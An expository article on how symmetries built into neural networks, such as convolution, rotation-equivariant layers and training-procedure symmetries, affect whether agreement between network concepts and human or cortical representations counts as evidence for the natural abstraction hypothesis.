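# Symmetries Built into Neural Networks by Their Designers, and Agreement with Human Concepts

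## Why a network's built-in structure matters when its concepts match ours

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs for a set of examples. Before training, engineers choose the network's architecture (which operations it performs, and in what order), and this determines much of what the network can compute. A convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition through most of the 2010s, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. It therefore processes a cat in the left half of a photograph much as it processes one in the right half, even if the training photographs showed cats in only one half.

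Researchers who look inside trained networks often find concepts that people recognise. For example, a single unit may respond to trees. Some researchers take this as evidence that the concepts reflect the world itself and that almost any competent learner would find them. That evidence is weaker the more the match results from structure that engineers built into the network.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

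The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the world has compact summaries which many different learners, including humans, will converge on using. A summary is a function f(X) of some complicated thing X that keeps only the information about X that helps predict the rest of the world. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post on the idea's implications and evidence, gives the example of an astronomer who models a star as a point mass to predict the path of one planet. The same point mass works for every other distant object, so the summary depends only on the star, not on which planet the astronomer was studying.

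The post divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: the information about a system that matters far away from it has far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures will end up using them.

The first claim could be true without the other two, since a world might compress well in several quite different ways. John Maxwell, whom the post cites, separates a "unique" version of the hypothesis, in which one definitive set of abstractions exists for everyone, from a "useful" version, in which different learners pick from a limited range of abstractions. Under the useful version, a match between a network's concepts and ours might show only that both picked the same abstraction, and the network's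 design could explain its pick.

Brains and artificial networks differ in material, size, history and (as far as anyone knows) learning rules. According to the argument from agreement, if both still arrive at the concept "tree", the simplest explanation is that trees form a compact cluster in the world and that prediction pushes any learner towards it. The post's evidence is the tree units and a unit in CLIP, an OpenAI network that connects images with text. The CLIP unit responds to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

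In a broader survey, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared 78 vision models with varying architectures, training objectives and datasets. Models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better. They suggest that networks may match brains because the two share tasks and data, since evolution honed human vision for tasks like detecting and classifying objects, and engineers train networks on the same tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but people chose those tasks for the networks, so the match would depend partly on human choices.

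### Inductive bias, invariance and equivariance

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others independently of the data. Suppose that every cat in a set of training photographs has both tabby fur and a cat's outline. A learner could label every photograph correctly using either cue. But the two cues would lead to different labels for a cat-shaped cushion with a floral print, and since the photographs don't favor either cue, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it uses.

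Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* attributes this partly to architectural bias, and Wentworth commented that one would expect convolution to favour repeating patterns. Built-in structure can therefore also move a network away from human concepts, and the worry about agreement arises where it happens to move the network towards them.

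Much of this built-in structure is symmetry. A symmetry group is a set of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, that can be combined and undone. For example, rotations of a square photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, because any two in succession equal one rotation in the set, and each can be reversed by a rotation in the set. Here, x is an image, g is a transformation in the group, gx is the transformed image, and f is the network or part of it.

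Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input is transformed:

f(gx) = f(x) for every g and every x.

If a classifier still labels a photograph "cat" after someone turns the photograph upside down, its output is invariant to that rotation.

Equivariance means that the output transforms in a matching way:

f(gx) = g f(x) for every g and every x.

If a network colours in the pixels belonging to a cat, shifting the photograph ten pixels to the right should move the coloured patch ten pixels to the right too. The g on the right-hand side acts on outputs, which need not be pictures. If f returns an arrow showing which way the cat faces, a quarter-turn of the photograph must turn the arrow the same way. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged.

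An architecture with a built-in symmetry satisfies the symmetry's equation for every setting of the weights, including the random ones it starts with. A learned symmetry usually holds only approximately, and it may fail on inputs unlike the training examples. So when a network with a built-in symmetry treats shifted cats alike, this is not evidence of anything the network learned.

### Where the structure comes from

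Designers add structure through a network's layers, through hand-chosen inputs and through the training data.

Layers are the most visible way to build symmetries into a network. Convolution combines a symmetry (it applies the same filter everywhere) with locality (each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input). Other layers build in rotational symmetry.

Hand-chosen inputs can also build human concepts into a network, even without a symmetry equation. Someone who wants a network to model the solar system can feed it raw telescope images or a table with one row per planet, listing position and velocity. The table divides the sky into bodies before training begins, so later finding that the network represents the solar system as a set of bodies reveals little about the network.

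Training data is the route people most easily overlook, because it works on networks with no special architecture. Data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data, teaches a symmetry without building it in. Photographers also point cameras at whole objects and tend to centre them, and labellers use ordinary human nouns. These less deliberate choices give a plain network a good deal of help in finding human categories.

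### Two ways to measure agreement

Claims that a network "matches" people usually rest on one of two calculations. For both, researchers first show the same stimuli, such as 1,000 photographs, to the network and to a person or an animal.

The first method predicts recorded brain responses by linear regression. Using, for example, 800 of the photographs, the researcher finds the weighted sum of a layer's units that best reproduces the response of one recorded neuron or one small patch of brain. The score, often a correlation, measures how well the same weighted sum predicts responses to the other 200. A layer may have many thousands of units, which gives the regression many ways to fit the responses. A high score therefore shows that the information is present in the layer and that a linear readout can extract it, but the layer may still organise the photographs quite differently from the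 brain.

The second is representational similarity analysis. The researcher measures how differently the network responds to the two photographs in every possible pair (100 photographs make 4,950 pairs), gets the same measure from brain responses or people's own similarity ratings, and correlates the two lists of numbers. The plain form of the method fits no weights, so it is a stricter test of the network. The correlation can still be high when the resemblance is crude, for instance if both lists mostly separate animals from everything else.

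Huh and colleagues compare models using one related to the second method. For each item, they list its k nearest neighbours under each of two models and calculate what fraction of each list also appears in the other. If k = 10 and the lists share four neighbours, the item scores 0.4. Their alignment score is the average over all items.

None of these numbers shows why a network agrees with humans. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because the network learned the relevant structure from a million photographs or because it had that structure from the start. One check is the untrained baseline, which is the network's agreement with humans when its weights are random.

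### The circularity objection

The circularity objection is the claim that agreement between a network and humans partly repeats what the network's designers put in. It can be set out in steps:

1. Designers choose layers, inputs and training data partly in the light of how people already perceive and describe the world.
2. Those choices raise the probability that the network's internal summaries will match human concepts.
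3. They raise it even for concepts that are not natural, that is, concepts which differently built learners would not find.
4. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
5. So a match in a network with this kind of structure supports the naturalness of a concept less than the same match would in a network without it.

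Most of the dispute is over the second and third steps. The first is hard to deny for human-written labels but less obvious for a symmetry that an engineer took from physics (whether such symmetries belong to the world anyway is a separate question). The fourth is ordinary probability theory, but how much a particular design raises the chance of a match is an empirical question. The design could barely affect the chance in one network and make a match almost certain in another.

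Bayes' rule makes the size of the effect explicit. Let N be the statement that a concept is natural and A the observation that the network agrees with people about it. Then

odds of N after seeing A = odds of N before × P(A | N) / P(A | not N).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and both rows start from even odds.

| | P(A given N) | P(A given not N) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of N after agreement | Probability of N after disagreement |
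|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture leaves the matter open | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Architecture nearly forces agreement | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | about 52% | about 9% |

In the second row, the network agrees with people more reliably, but its agreement is almost no evidence that the concept is natural. The numerator, the chance of a match when the concept is natural, barely changed, while the chance of a match when it is not natural rose from 0.30 to 0.90. Disagreement is still strong evidence that the concept is not natural, because a network is unlikely to miss a concept that its own design favours.

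The same arithmetic applies to combining matches from several networks. Two independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which would raise a probability of 50% to 90%. But matches from two convolutional networks trained on the same photographs are not independent. If the networks' common design explains the first match, it probably explains the second as well, and the combined ratio stays much closer to 3 than to 9. A survey of dozens of models therefore adds little evidence if the models are similar.

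(The word "circularity" has a neighbouring use in this debate. A commenter on *Natural Latents*, a post about the concepts behind a mathematical version of the hypothesis, worried that people have to use some of their own concepts even to describe the territory that is supposed to contain the natural ones. That problem would remain if every network were a blank slate.)

### Whether data outweighs the prior

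A version of the objection appears in work friendly to the hypothesis. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claims only that "AIs will develop abstractions similar to humans when they have similar priors", and adds that this may not always be so. By "priors" it mostly means prior knowledge and experience. Its example is quantum mechanics, which people find unintuitive because they grow up among objects that behave in a Newtonian way. Extending the point from experience to architecture is a small further step, since an inductive bias plays the same role as a prior. Some critics go further and attribute nearly all convergence to similarities between the learners rather than to the world.

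Wentworth replied that the dependence on priors is technically true, but that data should completely swamp it for an extremely wide range of priors.

A standard result is that observers who start with different expectations come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. Suppose one observer starts with no opinion about how often a coin lands heads, and another starts as if they had already seen 19 heads and 4 tails. After ten flips with six heads, the first estimates the chance of heads at 58% and the second at 74%. After 10,000 flips with 6,000 heads, both estimates are within a tenth of a percentage point of 60%. If networks and people are like these two observers, then with enough experience their starting points hardly matter, and a match between their concepts comes mostly from the world they both learned about.

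The reply is strong against soft preferences but weaker against guarantees. An observer who gives zero probability to a biased coin will never come to believe in one, however many flips they see. A built-in symmetry is a prior of this kind, because no setting of the weights breaks it and so no amount of data can. Swamping is also mainly a result about predictions. Wentworth has said that his hypothesis concerns the structures that systems use internally, and that two systems could make identical predictions with very different internals. Data could therefore make a network's predictions match everyone else's while its design still influenced its internal concepts.

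How much influence a network's built-in structure still has depends on how rigid that structure is and how much data the network has seen. To find out, researchers can score the network's agreement with human concepts before and after training, then train a second network without the structure on the same data for comparison.

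## Convolution and rotation-equivariant layers: what they guarantee

Whether an architecture builds in a symmetry is a mathematical question. For convolution, a four-pixel image is enough to check the answer by hand.

### Four pixels in a ring

Take a strip of four pixels and join its ends, so that the left neighbour of the first pixel is the last pixel. Every pixel is dark (0) except the second, which is bright (1):

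x = (0, 1, 0, 0).

The filter replaces each pixel with its value minus that of its left neighbour. The second pixel becomes 1 − 0 = 1, the third becomes 0 − 1 = −1, and the other two stay at 0. The output is (0, 1, −1, 0), which marks where the strip gets brighter and where it gets darker again.

If the input shifts one place to the right, to (0, 0, 1, 0), the filter gives (0, 0, 1, −1), which is the old output shifted by the same amount. This property is called equivariance. The largest value in the output is 1 both times, so a network that ends by taking the maximum gives an invariant answer. The maximum shows that the strip gets brighter somewhere, but not where.

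A linear layer computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the input pixels. With four inputs and four outputs, it has 16 weights, which training can set freely. If the layer must also be equivariant to shifts, meaning that it commutes with them, only 4 weights remain free, because the weights for the first output pixel determine those for the other three. If the layer must also be local, with each output depending only on a pixel and its left neighbour, 2 remain free. Setting these to (1, −1), for example, gives the pixel minus its left neighbour.

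The reduction is much larger for real images. A 224-by-224 greyscale image has 50,176 pixels, so a linear map between two images of this size has about 2.5 billion weights. Shift symmetry cuts this to 50,176, and a three-by-three filter has 9.

### Why shift symmetry forces convolution

A convolution applies one set of weights h at every position. The theorem behind the counting above is that a linear map commutes with all shifts if and only if it is a convolution. That convolutions commute with shifts is easy to see from the example. The other direction takes three steps:

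1. Give the layer an image with a single bright pixel at position 0, and call the output h. In the example, h = (1, −1, 0, 0).
2. Since the layer commutes with shifts, an image with a single bright pixel at position j must produce h shifted by j places.
3. Every image is a weighted sum of single-pixel images, and the layer is linear, so its output is the same weighted sum of shifted copies of h:

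output(i) = Σⱼ x(j) h(i − j).

That formula is the definition of convolution, so any linear layer with shift symmetry must be a convolution. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews Kondor and Trivedi's broader theorem that a neural network is equivariant to a group exactly when it has a convolutional structure for that group.

Networks also need nonlinear steps, such as setting every negative value to zero. These apply the same function to every pixel, so they also commute with shifts, and a stack of convolutions and nonlinear steps is equivariant from end to end. If the last step averages over all positions, the result is invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, stress that this guarantee holds for any pattern, including patterns unlike anything in the training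 data. However, it depends on a condition, described below, that most practical networks violate.

### Four rotations of one filter

Ordinary convolution does not build in rotation. "Pixel minus left neighbour" responds to vertical edges, and after someone turns the picture on its side it no longer responds to the same edges. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended convolution to other groups by changing one thing. An ordinary convolutional layer compares the image with shifted copies of a filter. Their group convolution compares it with copies transformed by every element g of a chosen group:

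output(g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where f is the image, ψ is the filter and y runs over the pixels. One of their groups, p4, contains all shifts and quarter-turns and their combinations. The output then has four numbers at each position, one for each orientation of the filter.

For example, turning the filter "pixel minus left neighbour" anticlockwise in quarter-turns gives "pixel minus the neighbour below", then "pixel minus right neighbour", then "pixel minus the neighbour above". The table shows the four filters' responses at the edge between the dark left half and bright right half of a picture, before and after a quarter-turn anticlockwise moves the dark half to the bottom.

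| Filter | Dark left, bright right | After the quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel minus left neighbour | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel minus neighbour below | 0 | 1 |
| Pixel minus right neighbour | −1 | 0 |
| Pixel minus neighbour above | 0 | −1 |

The quarter-turn moves every response down one row, and the last row wraps round to the first, much as a shift moved the values round the ring of four pixels. The edge also turns within each filter's output. The largest of the four responses is 1 before and after the turn, so taking the maximum over orientations gives a rotation-invariant value. Training sets the weights of only one filter, since the other three are copies.

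The layer at which the network takes the maximum over rotations affects its accuracy. A corner consists of two edges at a right angle, and a layer that has discarded the orientation of each edge can't tell a corner from two parallel edges. Cohen and Welling tested this on 62,000 handwritten digits, each turned by a random angle. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. A network that took the maximum after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that kept the orientations until the last convolution misclassified 2.28%, with about the same number of weights.

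The exact guarantee covers only quarter-turns. A 30-degree turn is not in the group, so any tolerance to it comes from training or approximation.

Cohen and Welling also tried CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, where objects usually appear upright. Building in quarter-turns and mirror reflections still lowered one network's error from 9.44% to 7.59%. So a built-in symmetry can improve results on data that lacks it, and a designer cannot infer from a better score that the world has that symmetry. One plausible reason for the improvement is that small parts of a picture, such as edges and corners, occur in every orientation even when whole objects don't.

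### Deriving an architecture from its domain

In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein proposed defining each kind of geometry by the transformations that leave its properties unchanged. Euclidean geometry studies lengths and angles, which shifts and rotations preserve, while affine geometry studies parallelism, which a larger group of transformations preserves. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to neural networks. A designer first chooses the domain on which the data are defined, then the group of symmetries of that domain, and then layers that respect the group. Choosing a grid of pixels and the group of shifts leads to convolutional networks. A graph, a collection of points joined by links, has no natural order for its points, so the group consists of all reorderings, which leads to graph neural networks.

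One argument for building in structure is that a learner would need too much data without it. Suppose we know only that a function of d inputs changes smoothly. If each input can be high or low, the space divides into 2^d regions, and the function could do something different in each. A 32 by 32 greyscale picture has d = 1,024, which gives 2^1,024 regions, or more than 10^308. No dataset covers that many, so learning is possible only because real problems have additional regularities, such as symmetry.

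Bronstein and colleagues attribute these regularities to the structure of the physical world. If they are right, a designer who builds in shift symmetry is copying a fact about the world rather than a human concept, which weakens the circularity objection for such symmetries. This argument helps less with the first step of the recipe. Treating a photograph as a grid of pixels assumes very little about what it shows, but a graph with one point per planet builds in a human concept, just as a table with one row per planet does.

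### What the layer leaves open

The two free weights in the four-pixel example could be (1, −1), which marks edges; (1, 1), which blurs; or (0, 0), which discards everything. The layer commutes with shifts in all three cases, so the architecture determines how a feature moves when the picture moves but leaves the choice of features to training.

The symmetry does put one constraint on categories. Suppose the network gives two inputs x and y the same output, so that f(x) = f(y). Then for any transformation g in the group,

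f(gx) = g f(x) = g f(y) = f(gy).

Cohen and Welling observe that if a shift-equivariant network treats two faces as the same, it must still do so after both are shifted by the same amount. This doesn't determine whether the network groups the two faces together, or groups a face with a dinner plate. If researchers find a unit that responds to trees anywhere in a picture, the designers may have built in its ability to respond at every position, but shift symmetry alone doesn't explain why it responds to trees.

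That only partly answers the circularity objection. Locality and symmetry together make some features much easier to learn than others, so a network can be very likely to learn a feature that its architecture does not guarantee.

### How striding and padding break the symmetry

Most convolutional networks shrink the picture in stages, which saves computation and lets later layers cover more of the scene. A common method is striding, which keeps only every second pixel. In the four-pixel example, the output before the shift was (0, 1, −1, 0), and keeping the first and third values leaves (0, −1). After the shift, the output was (0, 0, 1, −1), and keeping the same positions leaves (0, 1).

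No shift turns (0, −1) into (0, 1), so equivariance is lost. The maximum changes from 0 to 1, so invariance is lost too. Shifting the input by two places instead gives (−1, 0), which is a shifted copy of (0, −1). A stride of 2 therefore preserves the symmetry only for even shifts.

Further strides make this worse. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) tracked equivariance through a network that halves its resolution five times. Equivariance was exact for every whole-pixel shift until the first halving. After that, it was exact only for shifts by multiples of a step that doubled with each halving, from 2 pixels after the first to 32 after the fifth. The images were 32 pixels wide with joined edges, so a 32-pixel shift returns every pixel to where it started, and the exact guarantee at the last layer covered no real shift.

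Borders cause a separate problem, because a filter at the left edge of a picture needs a value for a neighbour that doesn't exist. The usual remedy is zero padding, which surrounds the picture with zeros. For a uniformly bright strip, (1, 1, 1, 1), "pixel minus left neighbour" gives (0, 0, 0, 0) on the ring but (1, 0, 0, 0) with zero padding, because the first pixel now has a dark neighbour. Later layers can use that 1 as a marker for the left border and compute positions from it. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) make the same distinction in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, where they say that convolutional networks are shift-equivariant if the edges wrap round and that zero padding breaks this.

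Networks do use the marker. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes a test in which position was irrelevant to the task, but one class always appeared near the top of the training images and the other near the bottom. Networks with the usual zero padding did well on test images with the same arrangement but poorly on those without it. A wider band of zeros, which lets every weight in the filter pass over every pixel, removed the problem. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that zeros gave a network more information about position than other common kinds of padding, such as reflecting the image, repeating its edge or wrapping it around.

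### How much the broken symmetry matters in practice

Azulay and Weiss moved or resized each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, a change people can't see, and counted how often the top label from each of six convolutional networks changed. When they moved the edges of a crop, the label changed for roughly 5% to 14% of the images. When they first shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, the label changed for up to 29%.

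Training on randomly shifted crops had not made the networks shift-invariant either. They were stable on photographs that resembled the training set and unstable on unusual ones. Nearly all of ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups of a centred face, so training had made the networks stable to shifts mainly for pictures composed that way. By contrast, a small network without striding was exactly shift-invariant on CIFAR-10, at similar accuracy, but avoiding striding takes a lot of computation for large pictures.

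Zhang's remedy was to blur before discarding pixels, which is standard practice in signal processing. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained without shifted copies of the pictures gave two random shifts of the same picture the same label 88.1% of the time. The strongest blur raised this to 98.1% and raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The gain in consistency on ImageNet was smaller, about two percentage points for a widely used network. Azulay and Weiss found that these blurred networks still changed their label about 15% of the time on the shrunken photographs. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps, which can bring back the sharp detail that the blur removed. In their example, a blurred and subsampled signal is (0, 4, 4, 0) before a shift and (1, 6, 1, 0) after it. Both sum to 8, but after a threshold sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums are 0 and 6.

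Newer designs have since fixed much of the problem these measurements found. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) replaced the fixed rule for discarding pixels with one that depends on their values. In the four-pixel example, a rule that keeps whichever half of the pixels contains the largest value would keep (1, 0) before the shift and (0, 1) after it, which are shifted copies of each other. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also modified the nonlinear steps and extended the invariance to shifts by fractions of a pixel. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) did something similar for a transformer, which normally has no built-in shift symmetry. Its small version kept the same label after a random whole-pixel shift 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the unmodified network, with almost the same accuracy.

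Most of these guarantees concern cyclic shifts, where pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. But when a camera turns, one column of the scene disappears and a new one enters. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested these realistic shifts by checking whether a one-pixel move changed which other photograph a network represented as most similar. At least one such move changed the match for about 40% of test images in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large models trained on very large image collections, and for about 11% in the alias-free convolutional network. No useful network could bring this to zero, because enough one-column moves can turn any picture into any other, and a network whose output never changed under such moves would have to give every picture the same output.

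The accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks still depends on how far the input is shifted. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that a standard design, even with averaging over all positions at the end, is most accurate when the shift lines up with the stride and less accurate in between. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) proposes another method of downsampling.

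Comparing a built-in symmetry to a prior that no data can overturn is therefore more accurate for the idealised layer than for most working networks. A typical convolutional classifier has exact shift symmetry in its first layers and a strong but imperfect tendency towards it in later layers, where researchers usually look for human concepts.

### Symmetries of the training procedure

A fully connected network has less built-in structure. Every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before, without filters or any built-in distinction between neighbouring and distant pixels. Large enough networks of this type can approximate almost any function, but as Bronstein and colleagues note, this does not mean that they have no inductive bias.

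Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, traced part of this bias to the training procedure. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting the right weights to zero and making others equal. The difference between the two must therefore lie in which weights training finds. Write A(D) for the trained network that procedure A produces from dataset D. The procedure is equivariant to a transformation g if

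A(gD)(gx) = A(D)(x).

If every training example and the test example are transformed in the same way, the prediction stays the same or, when training starts from random weights, the probability of each prediction does. This is a symmetry of the learning procedure, and the trained network itself need not have any symmetry.

Standard training of a fully connected network is equivariant to every rotation of the input space. A picture with d pixels is a point in a space with d dimensions, and a rotation of that space generally mixes every pixel with every other, so the result looks like noise, not like a turned picture. The symmetry arises because the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W. For any rotation R, replacing x with Rx and W with WR⁻¹ leaves the product the same, and each step of gradient descent preserves this relation. If the starting weights are independent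 draws from a bell curve, W and WR⁻¹ are equally likely starting points. The network therefore learns from the mixed-up pictures exactly as well as from the originals.

This indifference makes a toy task harder to learn. Each example has d pixels, all zero except one, which is either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. A rotation-equivariant learner can use only the angles between the test example and the training examples. If the test example's non-zero pixel was always zero in training, the test example is at right angles to every training example, so the learner can only guess and is right half the time. With 1,000 pixels and 400 training examples, at least 600 pixels were never non-zero in training, so the error is at least 30%. A network that uses the same weight at every pixel and adds up the results needs to learn only the sign of that weight.

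Their main theorem concerns a less artificial task. The input has two halves of d numbers each, all drawn from a bell curve, and the label indicates which half has the larger sum of squares. For a fixed level of accuracy, a suitable two-layer convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that doesn't grow with d, while any rotation-equivariant procedure needs on the order of d² examples. Such a procedure performs equally well on every rotated version of the task, so it must use the labels to determine which version it was given. The relevant rotations have d(d − 1)/2 free angles, or 523,776 if each half is a 32 by 32 picture, and each label supplies at most one bit of information.

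The theorem's convolutional result assumes a procedure that finds the best-fitting weights, which gradient descent can do if it trains only the second layer. Li and colleagues also chose a task that suits convolution. Still, they found a sizeable gap in practice when they trained networks to tell whether the first colour channel of real CIFAR-10 photographs was stronger than the second.

The symmetry of learning also depends on the training algorithm, as these cases for fully connected networks show:

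| Training algorithm | Starting weights in the first layer | Changes to the data that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adam or AdaGrad, which adapt the step size for each weight | independent draws from one distribution | any reordering of the pixels |
| Gradient descent with momentum | independent draws from a bell curve | any rotation of the input space |
| Newton's method | all zero | any invertible linear map |

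Adam and AdaGrad break the full rotation symmetry, but a fixed scrambling of the pixels still doesn't affect them. For these optimizers, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap, with the number of examples needed growing in proportion to d. The task is to tell two adjacent white pixels from two separated ones, which is hard for a learner that has no information about which pixels are adjacent.

A network without convolution still has a prior. It treats neighbouring pixels as no more related than distant ones, which is less realistic than convolution's assumption that neighbours belong together. If a fully connected network trained on a modest dataset fails to find the concept "tree", this is weak evidence against the concept, because a tree is defined by its spatial arrangement and the network started with no information about which pixels are close together. A success would count for more,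 since the network had to learn that spatial structure from the data.

The theorem also qualifies Wentworth's reply that data swamps the prior. More examples would eventually let the fully connected network solve the task, but two networks that can represent the same function can need very different amounts of data to learn it. For two colour channels of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of free angles is about 1.26 billion, while the ImageNet training set has 1.2 million photographs. These figures don't show how much data a real concept needs, because the theorem doesn't fix the constant in front of d² and natural concepts may be easier than this task.

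## Untrained convolutional networks that predict activity in the visual cortex

Designers based convolutional networks partly on studies of the brain, which makes any resemblance between the two harder to interpret. A network could match the cortex because its designers copied it, without having learned anything about the world.

### From a cat's cortex to the convolutional layer

In the late 1950s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They worked mainly in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge or bar at one angle in one small part of the cat's view. Others, which they called complex, also responded best to one angle but kept responding when the edge moved slightly. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell collects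 signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring positions.

In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this scheme into the Neocognitron, an artificial network for recognising handwritten characters. It alternates layers that detect small patterns with layers that tolerate small shifts of those patterns, and units that detect the same pattern at different positions share their weights. In today's terms, the detecting layers are convolutions followed by a nonlinear step, and the tolerant layers do pooling, which replaces a small neighbourhood of outputs with its average or maximum. Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained networks of this general design, called LeNet, to read digits.

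*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) recounts how Yamins and colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks to categorise objects and used them to predict neural recordings from monkeys. The final layers best predicted activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area involved in recognising objects. Intermediate layers were better at predicting activity in V4, which lies between V1 and IT.

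There may be some circularity in using convolutional networks to predict cortical activity, because engineers based the networks on the cortex. But they copied it loosely. Each cell in the cortex has its own connections, and nothing forces cells at different positions to have identical weights, as a convolutional network does. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, calls weight sharing a crude approximation of the real arrangement. Convolution also follows mathematically from shift symmetry, without any appeal to biology. Locality, the nonlinear step and pooling have a clearer biological origin.

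### Brain predictions from random weights

Researchers can test how much a network's design contributes by leaving its weights random. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) did this with dozens of networks in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they used convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. In each design, they widened the last layer by orders of magnitude, which gave it many more random features. They then used linear regression to predict brain activity from those features. The brain data were recordings from single cells in monkey V4 and IT, and functional MRI scans of people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which measure changes in blood oxygen in small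 blocks of brain tissue called voxels.

Random features can predict a brain cell's response because the regression is fitted to find a weight for each feature. Take a picture with two pixels, a and b, and a cell that responds whenever they differ. Its response is 1 to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 to (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighted sum of a and b reproduces this, because weights that give 1 for each bright pixel alone give 2 for both together. A layer without a nonlinear step computes only weighted sums of pixels, so making it wider doesn't help. With a nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero, one unit can compute max(0, a − b) and another max(0, b − a), and the two add up to the cell's response. In a layer with thousands of random units, some will be close to these two without training, and the regression can give them large weights.

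All three designs improved as they grew wider, but the convolutional networks improved much more than the other two. The best convolutional networks combined pooling, nonlinear steps, and more filters in each successive layer. On monkey IT, some untrained convolutional networks rivalled AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, trained on ImageNet. On the human scans, the best ones came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its score in higher areas. The fully connected networks and transformers did worse throughout, even with the same number of features, so the convolutional networks' lead did not come from giving the regression more features.

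Kazemian and colleagues also removed parts of the convolutional design. Without the nonlinear step, scores dropped sharply and extra width stopped helping, as the two-pixel example would suggest. They then shuffled the pixels of the pictures, so that each filter combined scattered points instead of a contiguous patch. Scores fell again, although the network had about the same number of weights and still applied each filter everywhere, so weight sharing without locality was not enough. Fukushima took both locality and the nonlinear step from the cortex, which makes the historical circle more of a problem.

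The features of the best untrained network could predict the activity of cells in an area that supports object recognition, but they did not make human categories easy to read out. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on these features to name types of scene, it did far worse than one using features from a trained AlexNet.

In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary published alongside the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) write that structure alone can "help to explain" the match, which leaves room for learning to contribute. Kazemian and colleagues also leave room for learning. They suggest that development might resemble pruning and refining a very rich starting point, and they don't claim that the cortex is a bank of random features. AlexNet is also a fairly weak standard for comparison, since engineers have built much stronger trained networks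 since 2012.

Bronstein and colleagues' view that built-in structure copies regularities of the physical world may hold for locality too, and evolution may have given the cortex local connections for the same reason. In that case, the brain is evidence that locality is useful, but a network whose designers took locality from the brain adds no independent evidence.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that match the brain. With random weights, the best architectures matched the brain more closely than trained classifiers did, both by regression and by representational similarity analysis. Such a match shows what the architecture can do, but it is very weak evidence that a concept is natural, because the search selected the networks for matching the brain.

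### Early and late areas of the visual cortex

The evidence that random networks predict brain activity is strongest in V1. In an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Farahat and Vinck report that random-weight networks predicted V1 responses in people and monkeys as well as trained ones did. The successful networks set negative values to zero and used average or maximum pooling. Scores in V1 also rose with the network's complexity, meaning how nonlinear its activation functions and pooling are. That relationship was much weaker in the higher areas associated with object recognition. Farahat and Vinck conclude that networks with random weights predict activity in early but not late visual cortex.

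A difference like this makes sense because much of V1's activity depends on edges and contrast in small parts of the view, which random local filters already pick up. A late visual area responds differently to a face and a clock even if their edges are similar, and random filters are less likely to distinguish them.

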